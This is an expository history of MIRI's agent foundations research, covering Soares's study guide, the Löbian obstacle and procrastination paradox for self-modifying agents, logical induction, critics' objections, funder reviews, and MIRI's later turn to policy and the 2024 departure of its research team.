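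The copy of the guide stored in July 2026 still says that a formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty "does not yet exist". It also doesn't list *Logical Induction*, although Soares wrote the guide and co-wrote the paper, and MIRI added a note to the guide in the month the paper appeared. The statement is defensible if "theory" means a complete one, since *Logical Induction* offers only a partial solution. But a student who relied on the list would find only earlier attempts.

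### The Löbian obstacle

Vingean reflection, or reasoning with confidence about a more intelligent agent, matters most for a system that designs its own successors, because the final result depends on how well the original system judged them. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war will come up with strategies nobody listed in advance. If a system could work out and check everything its successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than the original. The system must therefore rely on general facts about how its successor reasons.

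MIRI studied this with formal proofs, partly because engineers already use formal methods where failure is very costly, as in autopilot software. In the simplest models of tiling agents, which can justify building successors that reason as they do, every agent takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe. Write □φ for "T proves φ". A parent that wants to build a successor using the same system then runs into trouble:

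1. The parent will build the successor only if T proves that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. From the successor's code, T can prove that the successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent needs □("this action is safe") → "this action is safe", for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves to be safe. The parent would have to find all those proofs itself.
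5. Suppose the designers instead gave T the rule "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. One such sentence is "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it would prove everything, including that every action is safe.

This is the Löbian obstacle. A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But the successor must choose an even weaker system for its own successor, and in the straightforward version of this scheme, the systems eventually become too weak for the agents to continue.

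A similar problem affects models unrelated to self-improving machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. The usual logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as the rule in step 5. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem, and warns that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use the vulnerable ones.

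### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust is also dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox concerns a series of agents, one for each day, whose only goal is for one of them to press a button, with no deadline. Each agent prefers not to press the button if it can prove that the goal will still be met, and accepts whatever its successor proves.

1. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
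2. If tomorrow's agent presses it, the goal is met. If tomorrow's agent finds a proof instead, today's agent accepts the conclusion, so the goal is met in that case too.
3. Today's agent has now proved that it can safely do nothing, and it leaves the button.
4. Every later agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

All the agents have proved something false, so their system is unsound. The last agent before a deadline would have to press the button, but without a deadline each proof depends on a later proof, and no agent ever acts. Soares concluded that a satisfactory system would have to "walk a fine line" between this failure and the Löbian obstacle.

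### Partial solutions

The guide lists several attempts to stay on that line. Parametric polymorphism, from the 2013 paper on tiling agents by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, leaves a number in the agents' axioms unspecified, so that parent and successor can use the same axioms. Fallenstein showed that in one version the agents still lose mathematical strength, and the method also restricts the goals they can pursue. A system nicknamed "Fallenstein's monster" avoids this loss, but Soares called it "hackish". He preferred another of Fallenstein's constructions, an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. The chain of trusted successors never ends, but each agent must trust a theory different from its own.

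*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions of this general kind from the tiling paper as clever but somewhat nonstandard. It suggests letting the new agent think but not act, which could mean restricting what a machine may rewrite in its own source code.

A formal language that could define truth for its own sentences would run into the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". "Definability of truth in probabilistic logic", by Christiano and colleagues, avoids this by replacing truth with probability. It shows that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it has access to them only to within an arbitrarily small error. In symbols, if a < P(φ) < b, then the system gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b". A sentence stating that its own probability is below 50% then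 causes no contradiction, because the system's access to that probability is too imprecise to settle which side of 50% it lies on. The system turned out to be unsound, however, and Fallenstein showed that it is subject to the procrastination paradox. Logical inductors later avoided the liar paradox through a similar limit on precision.

In the suggester-verifier model of Fallenstein and Soares, a powerful suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action is acceptable, and a simple verifier checks the proof before allowing it. The agent can replace its suggester without trusting the new one, but the obstacle returns when it needs to replace the verifier. Fallenstein and Soares found a toy scenario in which sound agents could gain high confidence in similar agents, but the model covers only slightly improved versions of the same design.

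How much the Löbian obstacle matters depends on how far an advanced system would rewrite itself. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling agents, thought it important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. But they were more excited about research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, which might make an AI's good behaviour easier to establish while still letting it become very powerful. That would remove much of the difficulty, but the system could never improve the fixed part.

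### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

Soares expected Vingean reflection to need logically uncertain reasoning in the end, and treated formal proof as a stand-in until a theory of such reasoning existed. *Logical Induction* supplied part of the link. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor satisfies

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes over time". If the inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above 90%, it should give φ a probability of about 90% or more now. This is the nearest probabilistic counterpart to "if provable, then true". It avoids Löb's theorem because it is approximate and slightly blurs the threshold p, which lets the inductor make exceptions for paradoxical sentences, where its later probabilities are bound to be wrong.

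A logical inductor makes no decisions, however, so its trust in its later beliefs does not show that an agent can trust its later actions. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent would tile. In *Understanding Trust*, dated 11 March 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched such proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory. They define trust through preference, so an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that self when given the chance.

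Their theorems about an agent that chooses one action at a time bear most on Vingean reflection, because only such an agent has later decisions to trust. Demski and colleagues began with the premise that the agent always coordinates with itself. They criticised this as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and replaced it with narrower assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes only a single later choice. Another, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax", is that the agent expects the result of a later calculation to be at least as good as the best action it could name now, even though it doesn't know what the calculation will select. This allows for a successor whose choices the agent cannot predict, but it assumes much of the trust that the theorem is meant to explain. They wrote that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer much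 practical advice.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, identifies another gap in the 2025 theorem, which assumes logical omniscience. It replaces the omniscient agent with one that learns through a logical inductor, and it shows that, under further conditions, the agent's incentive to modify itself falls to zero on average over time. The result requires assuming that the probabilities of the agent's choices in different situations are independent, accepting a weaker standard of optimality, or making the agent keep exploring. An average of zero also allows occasional mistakes, and a single bad self-modification could be permanent.

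## Why MIRI put theory first, and how it gave up the guide

Soares defended this research in other documents, most fully in a 2015 essay explaining MIRI's approach to donors and critics. The essay and his replies to objections rest on three premises: people must know what a safe system would be before they design one, researchers can work this out with little knowledge of current AI, and the theory can mature before anyone needs it.

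### Knowing the answer in principle

Soares began with a 2002 experiment in which two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a genetic algorithm, which evolves designs through variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design lacked the capacitors that human designers rely on. The tracks on its circuit board acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio. Soares expected a search process smarter than its designers to find many more such unexpected solutions. He considered testing essential, but thought people also had to understand why the process would produce only acceptable solutions.

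To find the gaps in that understanding, he asked what nobody could solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Brute force does solve some problems on such a machine. If an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers, a program can learn to answer well as follows:

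1. It treats every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. It discards the hypotheses that contradict what it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight.
3. It gives the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest.

This program needs only the predicted score, so it never has to look inside a hypothesis. But no box gives out scores for diamond, so the diamond-maker would have to look inside its own model of the world and recognise diamond there. The guide raises this problem under realistic world-models. Nobody knew how to write that program even for the Jupiter-sized computer, so Soares concluded that the obstacle was missing theory rather than slow hardware.

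Soares's main precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. The machine was a hoax, but in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation of the game. No real computer could finish that search, so Deep Blue relied on approximations when it beat the world champion more than four decades later. Soares argued that someone who understood no more than Poe was not ready to write a practical chess program. He cited Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability and the theory of computation by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church as other cases in which theory came first and proved useful.

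A commenter, Jacob Cannell, thought the argument reflected an old-fashioned taste for exact solutions. He compared modern AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations that are too complex to analyse and judge them by experiment. He suggested that engineers could test safety the same way, for instance on a hundred childlike AIs, and develop the safest designs further. He also suspected that imagining unlimited computing power made the problem harder, because a machine that models the distant future in full has to rank an enormous number of possible worlds, whereas a child starts with a small model and extends its values as that model grows.

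Soares answered that he didn't expect exact solutions either. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Their builders could have decided that rough rules were the best anyone would manage, but Judea Pearl and others then developed a theory of probabilistic models that replaced a whole class of those rules. Cannell replied that Pearl's models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced them nearly everywhere else.

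Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected a real explanation rather than "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The developers of today's leading systems would have to give roughly the second answer, so building powerful AI did not require the theory. But the premise was about safety, and a developer who can't explain how a system reasons still has trouble showing that it will reason safely.

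### Working without current AI

The spare-time programmer who asked Soares in 2014 to list an AI textbook also argued that MIRI should study practical designs alongside the theory, so that each could guide the other. Otherwise, he thought, MIRI might end up with a theory of safe systems that nobody could build. He drew this argument from the textbook's chapters on search. If every step offers b choices and the goal is k steps away, searching forward from the start means examining about bᵏ possibilities, while searching from both ends and meeting in the middle takes only about 2bᵏᐟ². With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 possibilities instead of a million.

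Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to define "friendly" precisely and was not yet searching for a design. Until it succeeded, it had no goal to search backwards from. Shannon's work hadn't needed the programming techniques of 1950 either.

Kaj Sotala, another participant in the discussion, was sympathetic to both sides but pointed out that Shannon knew the rules of chess. Sotala thought that if Shannon had looked for a formal method of winning any game at all, including football and twenty questions, he would probably have found nothing useful. Sotala also imagined practical AI researchers finding that VNM rationality was the wrong way to describe decisions and discovering a better one. Theorists who did not hear about this would keep working on a framework that could never give a useful answer, even on an infinite computer.

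Soares agreed that researchers had to understand computation and logic. He thought an AI textbook was more like a manual for an early programming language than like the rules of chess. He acknowledged that other approaches would make more use of current AI, but said three researchers could not try everything. This does not answer Sotala's second point. Soares himself was not sure VNM rationality would last, and theorists who ignored practical AI had one less way to find out whether it would.

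### Finishing in time

The programmer thought dangerous AI could be only 5 to 20 years away. Soares gave a 95% range of 5 to 150 years, with a mean of around 50. He did not want a plan that would fail half the time, so he agreed that MIRI had to be on a 20- to 30-year track.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker considering a large donation to MIRI, tried to judge how quickly the research was advancing and whether it mattered. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, chosen partly to show the work of newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about themselves. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei shared the reviewing with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100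 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem prover. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, was the most optimistic.

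The review largely missed MIRI's best result, logical induction, which had not yet been written up and which only Dewey and Christiano saw presented. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that two of the reviewed papers were not compelling on their own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the other gave a way to learn patterns such as the frequency of a digit. The simple methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction.

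Before the reviews came in, Soares predicted a lukewarm reception. For the paper on logical relations, he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would respond with "meh", and 20% each to "good" and "bad". He was less accurate about the other paper. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect, but one reviewer found several problems in the proofs and said the results could not be verified as they stood. Jessica Taylor of MIRI then published clarifications.

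Yudkowsky rejected mathematical difficulty as a measure of progress. He thought that any technique people could really use would have a simple core that a reviewer would find obvious in hindsight, and that complicated proofs showed where MIRI was still confused. This is a reasonable account of how foundations develop, but it gave a funder little basis for judging MIRI's progress. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was right, the review was poor evidence of failure, but MIRI had no comparable evidence of success.

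Soares traced most of the disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought it would be harder than they did to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason, and easier for basic research to change which kind of AI arrived first. The hope of changing what arrived first has fared badly, since deep learning produced the leading systems.

Dewey published his own critique in 2017. He shared the worry about developers who don't know what they are doing, but he had found no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. He thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if little other alignment research was done, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.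 He still wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing scale, because hardly anyone else would do it.

Soares replied that there were better precedents than the idealised agents Dewey had in mind, such as the Bayesian methods that machine learning researchers use to justify their algorithms. He compared the errors he feared to an early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He expected most serious flaws to leave developers with a system that didn't work, or one they could see was misaligned but didn't know how to fix, rather than to end in catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports an increase in the funding to $3.75 million over three years.

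### From engineering to policy

By then MIRI had itself begun to change course, starting a new line of research in 2017 that involved much more engineering. Soares outlined it publicly in 2018, but MIRI kept most of the results private. The change weakened the premise that researchers could make progress without building anything. MIRI still held that people had to understand a system before they could trust it, and it kept its agent foundations team.

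In March 2019 MIRI put a note at the top of Soares's guide encouraging computer scientists and software engineers to apply for workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs. They didn't need to know MIRI's research beforehand. For readers who wanted to learn about the research, MIRI recommended starting with *Embedded Agency* and the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which offered general advice on getting started, and then using the references in Soares's guide to study particular topics in more depth.

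The note recommended Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* as a set of problems to work on. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, such as 0 or 1 when squaring a number. Much of the mathematics in the guide's research subjects uses fixed points, including the sentences that refer to their own provability and the prices at which trading stops in a logical inductor. Garrabrant told people who asked what to study that he had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later ones much less so. He also advised them to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. He considered these nearly the same advice, because such theorems appear throughout mathematics.

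In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI (2024) wrote that it began pulling back from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 because such research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The 2017 push was an engineering programme, so its failure is little evidence about whether agent foundations was sound. But the complaint about speed applied to all alignment research, and it undercut the premise that the theory could mature in time.

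A second note followed in June 2022, when MIRI was hiring fewer people and not running its workshops for computer scientists. MIRI now recommended the field guide, a post on how to get into independent research, and a collection of its own conversations from late 2021. It referred further questions to the LessWrong forum or to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a separate organisation. MIRI offered no argument against anything the guide taught, so the note did not further weaken any of the three premises. The text under the notes still describes the old problems as MIRI's "current research program" and invites readers to apply for a research workshop.

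In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote that the organisation now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than expected. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on how long artificial general intelligence would take to arrive. Their median estimate was 9 years and their mean was 14.6. Soares had given a mean of around 50 years in 2014. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage and that its experience with agent foundations could inform safety standards.

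Bourgon's main reason for alarm was that people understood far too little about how to align such systems. Soares had argued the same in 2015, and the new policy still relied on that premise, but MIRI had stopped believing that researchers would learn enough before someone built such a system.

### The team's departure

At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had steadily lost hope that such research would produce important results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided to part ways. MIRI praised the team's work and did not say that the team had chosen the wrong problems.

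Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process and the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. He also criticised MIRI's earlier secrecy, which he thought had slowed research significantly by limiting feedback. He recalled an assumption at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers produced a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what.

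A commenter on MIRI's announcement raised a different objection, arguing that the point of pausing AI development is to use the extra time, and that unsolved alignment problems are an obvious use for it. Even if the plan was to wait for people with enhanced intelligence to solve them, the commenter added, those people would want as much earlier work as possible. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. He thought it was good on balance that the field existed.

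That reply is consistent, but it changes the explanation. A successful halt would lengthen "the relevant timeframes", so lack of time can't be the whole reason for dropping work that a halt would make more useful. The objection became more pressing in June 2026, when MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. It also welcomed a statement by the AI company Anthropic that supported having the option of a pause, partly to let alignment research catch up.

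### What took the guide's place

No single list replaced the guide. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published a study guide in 2021. It covers physics, economics and biology as well as mathematics, so its range is closer to that of Helm's old course list than to that of Soares's. Wentworth also wrote the post on independent research that MIRI recommended in 2022. Vanessa Kosoy later compiled a reading list for her own research programme, which applies the mathematics of machine learning to questions about agents. Both lists prepare readers for their authors' own approaches, not for a job at a particular institute.

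The research has dispersed in a similar way. Demski decided to keep working on tiling agents, in public where possible, and asked readers for monthly donations. He was also interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research. In 2025 he and two co-authors completed *Understanding Trust*, and researchers at Google and elsewhere wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

Several people had hoped that the former MIRI team would find a new organisation to work in. One commenter had drafted an open letter against the split, partly because he wanted the theory to be ready if AI systems became able to help with research. After talking to the team, he concluded that it would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work, with its own budget and agenda. A network called AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members but received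 relatively little money. One of the people involved later reported that the team still had no new organisation, and that researchers would probably have to apply for funding individually.
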